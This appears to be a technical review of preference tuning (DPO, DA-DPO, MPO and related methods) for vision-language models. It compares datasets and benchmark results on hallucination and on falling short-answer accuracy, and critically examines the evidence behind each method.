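Subtler cues may cause the same problem. The team trained reward models, which score single answers, on each dataset and tested them on held-out pairs. A LLaVA-1.5 reward model trained on POVID identified the chosen answer in 99% of POVID's pairs but only 24% of RLHF-V's. One trained on RLHF-V scored 86% on its own data and 12% on POVID. Guessing would give 50%, so both models had learned something that favoured the rejected answer in the other dataset. In POVID, the edited answer is always the rejected one, while in RLHF-V it is always the chosen one. The researchers suspect that the reward models had learned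 to recognise editing rather than errors. DPO uses the same pairs and could pick up the same cue, though the researchers did not test this directly.

Some later datasets try to remove such cues. According to *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025), CLIP-DPO selects pairs of answers that are similar in length but far apart in rank, and another method rewrites answers topic by topic so that both answers in a pair keep the same style.

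### Rejected answers from a masked image

Bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS), the Apple team's own method, makes rejected answers without human annotators or a stronger model. It starts with a correct answer and cuts each sentence at a random point. The model then finishes the sentence with about 99% of the image vectors masked, so most of the visual detail it adds is guesswork. In one example, Big Ben becomes a church steeple. Each new sentence starts from the correct text, which keeps the two answers similar in structure. If a sentence-comparison model rates the whole result as too similar to the original, BDHS tries again with a new mask and new cutting points.

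Zhou and colleagues used a related idea in the second training stage of POVID, where they added noise to the image and had the model predict the rejected answer token by token. Amirloo and colleagues found that this often produced nonsense, such as "The imageliner in the image is not. white." With heavy noise, the model also tended to comment on the blurred picture instead of inventing objects.

BDHS and POVID can be compared directly because both used the same 5,000 prompts and chosen answers. Coverage was 75.6% with BDHS, 71.8% with POVID and 68.1% for the untuned model. BDHS also raised the LLaVA-Bench score to 86.3, compared with 81.9 for POVID, and MM-Vet was almost the same, at 43.4. But BDHS scored only 2.71 on the image-checked MMHal-Bench, no better than before tuning, while POVID scored 2.93. The masked-image pairs thus improved detail more than they reduced hallucination in open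 answers. Generating the rejected answers during training, so that they reflected the model's current mistakes, raised the MMHal-Bench score to 2.99 and kept most of the gains in coverage and LLaVA-Bench.

BDHS looks much worse on the original MMHal-Bench, where the score fell from 2.95 to 2.61, perhaps because the text-only judge penalised the additional detail.

### Online, mixed and reinforcement-learning runs

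Except for the last version of BDHS, the DPO runs described so far used pairs that were complete before training began. Online DPO uses only a dataset's prompts and images. The model generates new answers as it trains, and a judge, here LLaVA-1.6-34B, picks the better one. Mixed DPO draws about half of its pairs from the dataset and half from the model's new answers. The table gives a range for the untuned model where the paper reports two values.

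| Training | Prompts from | POPE | MMHal-Bench, image-checked | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Coverage (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 86.4 | 2.71–2.75 | 79.0–80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| DPO | POVID | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 40.6 | 73.5 |
| Online DPO | POVID | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 43.3 | 68.5 |
| Mixed DPO | POVID | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 42.8 | 74.5 |
| DPO | RLHF-V | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 37.2 | 64.3 |
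| Online DPO | RLHF-V | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 41.0 | 68.1 |
| Mixed DPO | RLHF-V | 85.6 | 3.16 | 78.5 | 41.1 | 67.8 |

In the RLHF-V rows, online DPO used the dataset's prompts and images but not its answers. It reduced hallucination as much as training on those answers did, but LLaVA-Bench and coverage stayed near their starting values. The large losses on those two measures must therefore have come mainly from the dataset's answers. MM-Vet still fell by 2.9 points, so the prompts may account for part of the loss there.

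With POVID, mixed DPO kept the dataset's gains in POPE and coverage and avoided most of the loss on MM-Vet. It had no such advantage with RLHF-V, where online DPO already beat ordinary DPO on nearly every measure. Mixing therefore helps when the dataset adds something the model's own answers lack.

The results of online training also depend on which model judges the answers. When LLaVA-1.6-7B judged its own answers to the POVID prompts, its MM-Vet score fell to 40.7, compared with 43.3 under the 34-billion-parameter judge, and its image-checked MMHal-Bench score stayed at 2.72. On held-out VLFeedback pairs, the smaller judge picked the right answer 79% of the time and the larger one 91%.

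Amirloo and colleagues also used their reward models for reinforcement learning with two algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO judges each answer against the average of the other answers sampled for the same prompt. With a reward model trained on POVID, the model's responses collapsed during training. A reward model trained on VLFeedback gave stable runs, in which the model answered POVID's prompts:

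| Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench, image-checked | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Coverage (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 87.5 | 3.09 | 80.2 | 40.5 | 67.2 |
| RLOO | 87.2 | 2.72 | 78.7 | 42.3 | 64.6 |

Neither algorithm reliably beat ordinary DPO. The team notes that the changes resemble those from DPO on POVID more than those from DPO on VLFeedback, although the rewards came from VLFeedback. They take this as a sign that prompts and images have a strong influence of their own. The resemblance holds for POPE and MM-Vet but not for coverage, which rose with DPO on POVID and fell with both algorithms. Runs with higher rewards did not score better on the benchmarks, and a larger β gave better results.

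### Pairs that test whether an answer does its job

Datasets that target only hallucination provide little training signal for other abilities, and Qiu and colleagues still observed losses in general abilities in 2026. Wang, Liao and colleagues instead built preference pairs based on whether an answer fulfils its instruction, a method they call instruction-oriented preference alignment (IPA). IPA starts from existing questions with reference answers, including questions about charts, documents and science.

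Qwen2-VL-7B and several comparable or weaker models answer each question, sometimes from a blurred or otherwise altered image. Another copy of Qwen2-VL criticises and revises the answers. A further copy checks whether the reference answer follows from each response, and whether the response omits important details, contradicts the reference or disobeys the instruction. Answers that pass every check become chosen answers, and the rest become rejected ones. The check allows extra correct detail, so it does not favour short answers in the way that counting errors does.

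If no answer to a question passes, the question goes through a second round with models improved by DPO, and a third in which the reviser can see the reference answer. The team compared the resulting 89,000 pairs with five other datasets by training Qwen2-VL-7B on each with the same settings. RLAIF-V and Topic-Overwrite target hallucination, and MMPR is the set of three million pairs that had raised InternVL2's average on text-only tests. HallusionBench tests for visual illusions and misleading language expectations, MMMU covers many academic subjects, MMStar tests general visual skills, and OCRBench tests reading text in images.

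| Preference data | HallusionBench | POPE | MMMU | MMStar | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | OCRBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.0 | 86.2 | 53.8 | 60.7 | 63.1 | 76.6 | 86.2 |
| RLHF-V | 50.2 | 86.4 | 52.9 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 76.6 | 86.3 |
| RLAIF-V | 50.2 | 86.5 | 53.8 | 61.1 | 58.2 | 78.8 | 86.4 |
| VLFeedback | 52.2 | 84.7 | 53.7 | 60.7 | 60.6 | 81.4 | 86.6 |
| Topic-Overwrite | 50.3 | 86.4 | 53.6 | 60.9 | 60.0 | 78.9 | 86.1 |
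| MMPR | 53.4 | 86.4 | 54.3 | 58.5 | 61.7 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| IPA | 54.3 | 87.2 | 54.6 | 61.7 | 64.2 | 84.0 | 87.3 |

IPA was the only dataset that raised every score in the table. The other five lowered MM-Vet by 1.4 to 4.9 points. However, most of IPA's gains are only about one point, and the table has one result per dataset. IPA's 7.4-point gain on LLaVA-Bench could partly reflect longer answers, since the revision step adds detail and the tuned model writes more in several of the published examples. Length is less likely to explain the gains on MMMU or OCRBench. The published datasets also range from a few thousand pairs to three million, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how each team built its pairs.

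The same pairs improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, from 57.6 to 59.8 on MMMU, from 64.7 to 66.5 on MMStar and from 65.6 to 68.3 on MM-Vet. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) reports similar gains from tuning this model with rejected answers designed to make it rely more on the image. MMStar rose from 62.0 to 63.0 and MM-Vet from 62.2 to 64.4. The two studies' scores for the untuned model differ by 2.7 points on MMStar and 3.4 on MM-Vet, more than either method gained, so comparing their final scores cannot show which method is better.

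Data that suit a strong model can harm a weaker one. Training on the full IPA dataset lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance. After Wang, Liao and colleagues removed samples with responses longer than 150 words, training on the rest raised its MM-Vet score from 29.2 to 34.1 and its POPE score from 84.8 to 85.7. They suspect that LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, with a resolution of only 336 by 336 pixels, cannot resolve the details that longer responses describe. Training on such responses could teach the model to mention details that it has to guess.

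## Falling accuracy on short-answer benchmarks

Preference tuning can raise a model's open-ended scores while lowering its accuracy on short-answer benchmarks. The DA-DPO paper (Qiu et al., January 2026) reports some of the largest losses. After DPO on the BPO preference pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 62.0% to 45.3% on GQA, while its LLaVA-Bench score rose from 63.8 to 70.5. Qiu and colleagues attribute the losses to preference pairs in which the better answer is too easy to recognise. Another possibility is that the tuned model still produces correct answers, but not in the format the benchmarks require.

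### Losses on three LLaVA models

| Model | Preference tuning | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception | MME reasoning | POPE | LLaVA-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 62.0 | 66.1 | 1510.7 | 307.5 | 85.8 | 63.8 |
| | DPO (released weights) | 45.3 | 57.8 | 1409.4 | 315.0 | 84.3 | 70.5 |
| | DA-DPO | 59.8 | 64.8 | 1406.6 | 323.2 | 85.9 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 63.0 | 67.5 | 1496.7 | 308.9 | 86.9 | 71.2 |
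| | DPO | 60.9 | 53.5 | 1450.6 | 276.4 | 86.0 | 74.1 |
| | DA-DPO | 61.5 | 61.4 | 1474.2 | 276.4 | 85.6 | 74.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 59.6 | 75.8 | 1580.4 | 406.4 | 87.2 | 80.0 |
| | DPO | 55.0 | 73.7 | 1545.4 | 364.6 | 86.1 | 72.9 |
| | DA-DPO | 59.2 | 75.6 | 1551.4 | 381.8 | 86.0 | 73.7 |

DPO lowered scores on GQA, SEED-Bench, MME perception and POPE for all three models, but the pattern of losses differed between models. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 lost 16.7 points on GQA and 8.3 on SEED-Bench. The 13-billion-parameter version lost only 2.1 points on GQA but 14.0 on SEED-Bench. LLaVA-OneVision lost 4.6 points on GQA and 2.1 on SEED-Bench. SEED-Bench has about 14,000 questions, which gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, so the choice of questions cannot explain differences of this size.

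The strongest model, LLaVA-OneVision, did not share the gain on open-ended questions either. It lost 7.1 points on LLaVA-Bench, perhaps because the chosen answers in BPO are worse than the ones it already gave.

For the 7-billion-parameter DPO row, Qiu and colleagues evaluated existing weights instead of training the model themselves. The dataset's creators, Pi, Han and colleagues (2024), had released those weights in *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*. Pi and colleagues made two passes through the data and used LoRA with a rank of 64, where the rank sets how many weights the method adds. Qiu and colleagues trained their DA-DPO version with one pass and a rank of 32. The drop to 45.3 therefore reflects a longer training run with more adjustable weights as well as a different loss.

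Pi and colleagues reported gains for these weights on LLaVA-Bench (63.8 to 71.6) and MM-Vet (31.7 to 36.8). They ran no short-answer benchmark, so their results did not show the loss.

Qiu and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback and 10,000 human-labelled pairs from the LLaVA-RLHF project:

| Preference data | Preference tuning | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception | LLaVA-Bench |
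| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 62.0 | 66.1 | 1510.7 | 63.8 |
| VLFeedback | DPO | 59.8 | 63.5 | 1368.5 | 72.1 |
| | DA-DPO | 60.3 | 65.0 | 1422.7 | 73.0 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | DPO | 60.7 | 64.5 | 1415.9 | 68.7 |
| | DA-DPO | 60.9 | 64.8 | 1464.1 | 71.3 |

With these datasets, DPO lowered GQA and SEED-Bench scores by only 1.3 to 2.6 points, in line with LLaVA-1.6's small GQA loss on the full VLFeedback dataset. BPO has 18 times as many pairs as either sample, so dataset size may explain much of the contrast. But MME perception fell more with VLFeedback, by 142 points, than with BPO.

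### Overfitting to pairs that are easy to tell apart

A preference pair is easy if its two answers differ obviously and hard if they differ in a small detail. Qiu and colleagues argue that a model quickly learns to tell apart the answers in easy pairs and keeps widening the gap between them, while it learns little from pairs that require a close look at the image. Lu, Wu and colleagues, in *DAMA*, describe the same imbalance. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* also links DPO to shortcut learning.

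The pairs have no difficulty labels, so Qiu and colleagues estimate difficulty with two existing models. Each model scores both answers in a pair, and the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. A large gap marks an easy pair. CLIP scores how well each answer matches the image, but it can process only the beginning of a long answer, so an error late in a long caption doesn't affect its score. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores each answer by its log-probability.

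LLaVA and a large version of CLIP are good at different kinds of pair. On BPO's captions, CLIP scored the chosen answer higher 89% of the time, while LLaVA did so 51% of the time, which is about chance. On questions from conversations, CLIP was right in 59% of pairs and LLaVA in 85%. On questions about text in images, CLIP was right in 98% of pairs, which supports the claim that much of the dataset is easy.

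Qiu and colleagues convert each gap to a value between 0 and 1 according to where it lies in a normal distribution fitted to the whole dataset. A gap at the dataset's mean becomes 0.5, and a gap one standard deviation above it becomes 0.84. They then combine the CLIP value ĉ and the LLaVA value m̂, weighting each model by how often it ranks the chosen answer higher. For BPO this gives

$$\hat{\beta} = 1 + 0.53\,\hat{c} + 0.47\,\hat{m}$$

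A pair with ĉ = 0.84 and m̂ = 0.5 has a β̂ of 1.68. This factor multiplies the ordinary β in the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DA-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\hat{\beta}\,\beta\left[\Delta_w - \Delta_l\right]\right)$$

With β = 0.2, the effective β runs from 0.2 for the hardest pairs to 0.4 for the easiest.

This method gives easy pairs more weight than hard ones at the start of training and less weight later, although Qiu and colleagues describe it only as giving easy pairs less weight. If g is the gap in square brackets, a pair moves the model with strength β̂β·σ(−β̂βg). At the start g is zero, so the strength is 0.20 for the easiest pair and 0.10 for the hardest. The two are equal when both gaps reach about 4.4. At a gap of 10, the strength is 0.007 for the easiest pair and 0.024 for the hardest.

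To support the diagnosis, Qiu and colleagues held back 10% of the BPO pairs and divided them into four equal groups by estimated difficulty. During training, they tracked each group's reward, the scaled change in log-probability from the reference model. Rewards in the hard groups stayed below those in the easy groups throughout. With DA-DPO, rewards in the easy groups rose more slowly, and the area between the reward curves for the easiest and hardest groups was smaller. The pattern held for three ways of estimating difficulty and varied little over three random seeds.

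These curves show that DPO learns easy pairs more strongly, but they do not establish overfitting. Overfitting usually hurts performance on unseen examples, whereas here the rewards for easy pairs also rose on the held-back data. The curves also do not link the imbalance to accuracy on GQA or SEED-Bench. The modified loss nearly guarantees slower reward growth on easy pairs, because it reduces their influence on training sooner.

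A more direct test would be to train one model on easy pairs and another on hard pairs, then compare their short-answer scores. Qiu and colleagues ranked the data by difficulty, once with CLIP and once with LLaVA, and trained a separate model on each quarter of each ranking, but they reported only hallucination tests. Of those, POPE is the closest to a short-answer benchmark. All eight models scored between 85.6 and 86.5 on it, above the 84.3 of the released weights, and the models trained on the easiest quarters did slightly better than those trained on the hardest.

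### How much of the recovery comes from difficulty

Compared with the released weights, DA-DPO recovered 14.5 of the 16.7 points lost on GQA and 7.0 of the 8.3 lost on SEED-Bench. It recovered nothing on MME perception, which stood at 1409.4 after DPO and 1406.6 after DA-DPO. The comparison mixes the effect of difficulty with that of a larger β, though. The released weights used a β of 0.1, while DA-DPO's effective β averages about 0.3. A sweep over β on LLaVA-1.5-7B helps to separate them:

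| Loss | β | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO (released weights) | 0.1 | 45.3 | 57.7 | 1409.4 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 1369.1 |
| DPO | 0.3 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 1387.1 |
| DPO | 0.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 1402.4 |
| DA-DPO | 0.1 | 58.6 | 64.2 | 1398.2 |
| DA-DPO | 0.2 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 1406.6 |
| DA-DPO | 0.3 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 1414.2 |
| DA-DPO | 0.4 | 58.4 | 62.2 | 1378.2 |

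Plain DPO with a β of 0.2 or more scores between 56.8 and 58.9 on GQA, about the same as DA-DPO. Most of the recovery on GQA can therefore be achieved without estimating difficulty. It could come from the larger β, the shorter training or the lower LoRA rank. The two losses' scores also overlap on MME perception.

On SEED-Bench, by contrast, difficulty weighting does seem to help. All four DA-DPO runs beat all four DPO runs, and at an effective β of about 0.3, DA-DPO scores 64.8 against DPO's 54.7. Using either difficulty estimate alone gives most of the benefit, with scores of 63.8 for CLIP and 64.3 for LLaVA. Dividing LLaVA's log-probabilities by answer length still gives 64.1, so the benefit does not depend on rating short answers as easy.

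Discarding easy pairs gave lower scores than DA-DPO on both GQA and SEED-Bench, at every level of filtering tested. Qiu and colleagues removed the easiest 10%, 25% and 50% of BPO and trained with ordinary DPO on the rest. GQA scores were 53.4, 53.3 and 56.3, and SEED-Bench scores were 50.3, 51.1 and 52.2. The researchers argue that filtering also removes useful examples and makes the data less varied, whereas DA-DPO keeps every pair.

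That may be right, but whether filtering helped depends on the baseline. It raised the GQA score and lowered the SEED-Bench score relative to the released weights, but did the reverse relative to the plain DPO run with β = 0.2. It is unclear which β the filtered runs used, so neither comparison isolates the effect of filtering. In both, the two scores moved in opposite directions, which is odd if they measure the same underlying loss of visual ability.

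### Wrong answers or wrong format

Training on the BPO pairs could make a model more likely to answer in full sentences, which can lower scores on both GQA and SEED-Bench. The pairs come in roughly equal parts from detailed captions, questions about text in images, and conversations, while nearly half of LLaVA-1.5's original training examples asked for a word, phrase or letter. In the sample pairs that Pi and colleagues gave their error-writing model, even the answer to a question about the colour of an apple is a full sentence.

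One difficulty with this account is that the rejected answers in those samples are sentences too. DPO trains on the differences between two answers, so it does not directly teach the model to favour sentences. The drift would have to arise indirectly, for example if chosen answers are longer on average and training makes the model less likely to end its answer. The rise in coverage on AMBER after DPO is at least compatible with that.

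For answer format to explain the entire loss, the scorer would have to reject about 27% of the GQA answers that the 7-billion-parameter model previously got right, and 21% of the SEED-Bench answers that the 13-billion-parameter model previously got right. This could be checked by counting the saved outputs that are longer than a word or lack an option letter. The DA-DPO paper does not report such a count or specify the prompts or matching rules for GQA, SEED-Bench or MME, so the evidence is indirect.

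Some evidence favours the format explanation. SEED-Bench scores vary widely between very similar training runs. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the CLIP model used to estimate difficulty with a larger version, DA-DPO's score dropped from 64.8 to 56.2. When they also replaced LLaVA, it rose to 65.5. These swings seem more likely to reflect changes in the model's habit of answering with a letter than changes in its knowledge of images.

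Scores also fell less on yes-or-no tests. POPE fell by at most 1.5 points on the three LLaVA models, and a scorer can often recognise the answer in a sentence that begins with "Yes". This is only weak evidence that the losses come from scoring, because a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, which would also make a real loss look smaller. MME also consists of yes-or-no questions, and its perception score did not recover, which gives reason to suspect that part of the loss is real.

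A clearer case of apparent format failure comes from a different dataset, POVID. *S2H-DPO* (Shukla, Jandial and Ross, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on NLVR2 fell from 52.1% to 21.4% after tuning on POVID. In NLVR2, the model decides whether a statement about two photographs is true, so guessing would give about 50%. A model that had only lost the ability to compare photographs should have stayed near that level, so many of its answers were probably in a form that the scorer could not use. On MMStar, which uses single images, the same model improved from 32.9 to 36.2.

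Training on long answers does not have to reduce accuracy on short ones. *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* describes supervised training of a LLaVA model on 193,000 worked explanations, most of them around 100 tokens long, plus 450 examples to teach it which format each prompt called for. When asked for a short answer, the model averaged 69.7% over eight benchmarks, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on the formatting examples without the explanations. The 450 examples were apparently enough to preserve the short-answer format, at least under SFT. Adding similar examples to BPO would be a simple way to test whether they also preserve it under DPO.

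In the same study, changing only the prompt lowered one model's score on DocVQA, a test of questions about documents, from 78.0% to 68.8%. The first prompt asked for a short answer, and the second asked the model to reason first. This 9.2-point gap is larger than the released DPO model's loss on SEED-Bench, although asking for reasoning changes more than the answer's format.

DPO can also lengthen open-ended answers without making short ones less accurate. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, the model tuned only on image-understanding pairs wrote longer descriptions and still scored 83.4% on the short-answer benchmark VQAv2, the highest of the methods compared.

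More tolerant scoring would help settle the matter. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) tells models to answer its own test questions in a single word and accepts synonyms and plurals from a prepared list. Scoring the released DPO weights this way on GQA would show how many of the 16.7 points reflect wrong answers. For SEED-Bench, an evaluator could compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of scoring its written answer.

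### Newer models, with and without losses

The results on Qwen models released in 2025 are mixed. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with DA-DPO on 50,000 BPO pairs and conclude that it kept its general abilities:

| Model | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception | MME reasoning | POPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 62.5 | 75.9 | 1607.9 | 625.7 | 88.6 |
| After DA-DPO | 56.4 | 76.0 | 1561.5 | 623.9 | 80.6 |

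The conclusion holds for SEED-Bench and MME reasoning, but GQA fell by 6.1 points and POPE by 8.0. A drift towards full sentences probably did not cause the POPE loss, because the model only has to answer yes or no. Its coverage on AMBER also fell by 10.4 points, so tuning may have made it less likely to confirm objects that are in the picture. That would be a change in the model's judgement rather than in the format of its answers, and difficulty weighting did not prevent it.

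Shukla and colleagues found no such loss. They used DPO to improve answers to questions about several images, with 20,000 preference pairs at each of three levels. The question names the image to look at in the first level and asks for a comparison of named images in the second. In the third, the model must find the relevant image itself. After three passes through the data, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 62.2 to 62.5 on MMStar and from 83.1 to 83.6 on POPE. The smaller Qwen3-VL-2B rose by 0.2 points on each. These changes are too small to count as gains, but they show that DPO can leave single-image accuracy intact. The learning rate was 25 times the one Qiu and colleagues used for LLaVA-1.5, so a low learning rate is not the obvious explanation.

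The choice of pairs made a large difference on the multi-image tests, where Shukla and colleagues compared their data with MIA-DPO, an earlier method that uses only questions of the first kind. Both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Preference data | BLINK | MANTIS | NLVR2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.3 | 68.7 | 74.3 |
| MIA-DPO | 41.3 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| S2H-DPO | 55.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |

MIA-DPO lowered the model's score by 13.0 points on BLINK and 9.2 on MANTIS, while the more varied pairs improved both. Shukla and colleagues argue that training on easy questions teaches a model to rely on being told where to look. In a further experiment, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 44.8 over the three tests when trained on the first level and then the second, compared with 48.1 when trained on the second level alone. Qiu and colleagues' diagnosis is similar, but the problem they identify is easy contrasts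 between answers rather than easy questions. Shukla and colleagues also offer a different remedy, writing harder questions instead of reweighting existing pairs.

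## Loss terms added to preserve capabilities

The DPO loss itself allows some side effects, so better preference pairs cannot prevent all of them. The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, so training can lower it while making both answers less likely. Researchers have added terms that keep the chosen answer likely or make its probability depend on the image. Some of these terms clearly fix a particular failure, but the evidence that they also preserve a model's general capabilities is much weaker.

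### How the loss falls while the good answer becomes less likely

Suppose that training changes the log-probabilities of one preference pair as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Chosen | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | −50 | −52 |
| After training | −60 | −90 |
| Change | −10 | −38 |

The difference between the two changes is −10 − (−38) = 28. With β = 0.1, the scaled gap is 2.8 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.06, close to its minimum of zero. Yet the chosen answer has become about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely. This is an example of likelihood displacement. If the answer has 50 tokens, a typical token's probability has fallen only from 37% to 30%, but these small drops multiply over the whole answer.

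The gradient of the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the chosen answer as strongly as it lowers that of the rejected one. But the same model weights produce both answers, and the answers often share much of their wording, so an update that lowers the rejected answer's probability can lower the chosen one's too. When both fall, the probability of other answers must rise, because probabilities sum to one. The loss does not include those other answers, which may be worse than the rejected one.

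Wang and colleagues observed this fall in both probabilities when they applied DPO to their reasoning data. The tuned InternVL2-8B also gave poor explanations and often repeated itself. In 16.4% of its responses, a program could not extract an answer because of gibberish or repetition. On a question about two swimming times in a table, the model picked the correct option, then printed empty numbered steps until it reached the length limit. On a question about the temperature of two samples, it repeated the same statements about mass and kinetic energy without choosing an option.

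DPO may have damaged the model's ability to finish an answer more than its ability to reason. The DPO-trained model scored 72.7% with written reasoning on M3CoT, a benchmark of image questions that require several steps. If the 16.4% of responses without a usable answer come from the same test, the model was right in about 87% of the rest. This figure probably overstates its reasoning ability, since it may have failed to finish mainly on the harder questions.

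### The SFT and quality terms in MPO

Mixed preference optimisation (MPO), the loss that Wang and colleagues used for their main models, adds two terms to DPO:

$$L_{\text{MPO}} = 0.8\,L_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{quality}} + L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The SFT term is the average negative log-probability per token of the chosen answer, where |y_w| is the answer's length in tokens:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

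The SFT term is meant to prevent likelihood displacement and the repetitive output that Wang and colleagues link to it. In the invented example, the SFT term rises from 1.0 to 1.2 as the chosen answer becomes less likely, but the weighted DPO term falls by 0.51, so their sum still decreases. The SFT term therefore penalizes displacement but does not rule it out. Its advantage is that it keeps working late in training. At a gap of 28, the DPO loss gradient has shrunk to about a ninth of its initial strength, while the SFT term still raises the chosen answer's log-probability as strongly as before.

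The quality term scores each answer separately, using a method called binary classifier optimisation (BCO). With Δ_w and Δ_l as the changes in log-probability from the reference model, it is

$$L_{\text{quality}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta_w - \delta) - \log \sigma(\delta - \beta\Delta_l)$$

An answer's reward is β times its change in log-probability. The term pushes rewards above the threshold δ for chosen answers and below it for rejected ones. Because δ is a moving average of earlier rewards, the term judges a response relative to those rewards, although Wang and colleagues describe it as learning the response's absolute quality. In the example, the chosen answer's reward is −1.0 and the rejected answer's is −3.8. With δ at zero, the chosen answer is below the threshold, so the term pushes its reward up. If rewards stay at this level, δ drifts towards their average of −2.4, and a reward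 of −1.0 is then above the threshold. A slow fall in both answers' probabilities may therefore add little to the loss.

Adding either term to DPO raised accuracy with written reasoning on M3CoT, from 72.7% to 78.9% with the SFT term, 78.5% with the quality term and 79.1% with both. M3CoT has about 2,300 test questions, so the gain over plain DPO is well outside the noise, but the differences among the three improved versions are within it. The SFT term needed a substantial weight. When the team reduced the weight from 1 to 0.01, the model again did worse with written reasoning than when it answered directly.

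The clearest improvement was in the share of broken responses, which fell from 16.4% with DPO to 0.4% with the SFT term and 0.3% with full MPO. This supports the link to displacement but does not prove it, because training on complete answers would teach a model to finish its responses regardless of what caused the repetition.

Evidence for using both terms together is weaker. Wang and colleagues trained InternVL2-8B on their full dataset with three losses, all of which included the SFT term:

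| Loss | M3CoT | MathVista | MathVision | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | POPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untuned) | 59.3 | 58.3 | 20.4 | 54.2 | 73.2 | 86.9 |
| DPO + SFT | 80.4 | 66.4 | 23.4 | 58.3 | 74.1 | 87.6 |
| Quality + SFT | 79.6 | 66.1 | 18.8 | 55.5 | 78.6 | 88.5 |
| MPO (all three) | 79.2 | 67.0 | 25.7 | 56.2 | 76.7 | 88.1 |

MPO was best only on the two mathematics tests, MathVista and MathVision. Adding the quality term to DPO and SFT raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 2.6 points but lowered the MM-Vet score by 2.1. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions and MM-Vet has 218, so neither change is reliable. The team's conclusion that MPO has the best overall performance depends mostly on MPO's lead on MathVision.

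Models trained with the added terms kept or improved most of these scores, but the table also has no row for plain DPO on the full dataset, so it doesn't show how much they would have lost without those terms. The SFT term directly protects only the kinds of answer in the training data, and InternVL2-8B still lost 2.2 points on the text-only MMLU after MPO.

### MPO at seven model sizes

The most extensive before-and-after comparison of MPO comes from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3*, a report on a later family of models from the same laboratory. They trained seven sizes with SFT and then with MPO on about 300,000 preference samples. The table gives the average over seven reasoning tests before and after MPO, followed by the change on each test:

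| Size | Average before | Average after | MMMU | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse | DynaMath | WeMath | LogicVista |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 24.6 | 25.1 | 0.0 | −1.4 | +5.0 | +0.6 | +1.6 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2B | 30.7 | 32.4 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −0.3 | +2.1 | +1.2 | +4.3 | +6.9 |
| 8B | 41.4 | 44.3 | +0.8 | +4.2 | +4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 | +4.4 | +0.9 |
| 9B | 41.6 | 43.1 | −1.3 | +2.7 | −1.3 | +3.1 | +3.7 | +1.3 | +2.7 |
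| 14B | 46.2 | 49.9 | 0.0 | +4.6 | +6.0 | +5.6 | +3.4 | +4.9 | +1.3 |
| 38B | 48.3 | 52.8 | +0.8 | +3.9 | 0.0 | +3.1 | +13.1 | +6.9 | +4.0 |
| 78B | 50.5 | 54.6 | 0.0 | +5.0 | +7.9 | +6.8 | +3.4 | +3.6 | +2.4 |

The average score rose at every model size, by 0.5 to 4.5 points. Of the 49 individual scores, 37 rose, 4 stayed the same and 8 fell. The largest drop was on MathVista for the 2-billion-parameter model, from 59.0 to 57.0. MathVista's usual test set has 1,000 questions, so this drop is about 20 questions and could be chance. But six of the eight drops are in the two smallest models, which suggests MPO is less dependable for them.

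One possible reason is that the small models learned from responses they would not have written themselves. The 8-, 38- and 78-billion-parameter models generated the responses, and all seven sizes trained on the same data. The 9-billion-parameter model, which accounts for the other two drops, also generated none of the responses and is built on a different language model from the rest.

On MMMU, the only test here that covers many academic subjects, the seven score changes after MPO average almost exactly zero. All of the improvement came from the mathematics and logic tests. The largest average gain, 4.5 points for the 38-billion-parameter model, falls to 3.1 points without that model's 13.1-point gain on DynaMath.

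Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to the training method rather than the data, because the MPO data were a subset of the SFT data. But even if the questions were the same, the MPO stage added newly generated answers and more training, which could also explain the gains. A control model trained with SFT on the chosen answers, like the one Wang and colleagues used for InternVL2, would have separated the effect of the loss from the effect of those answers.

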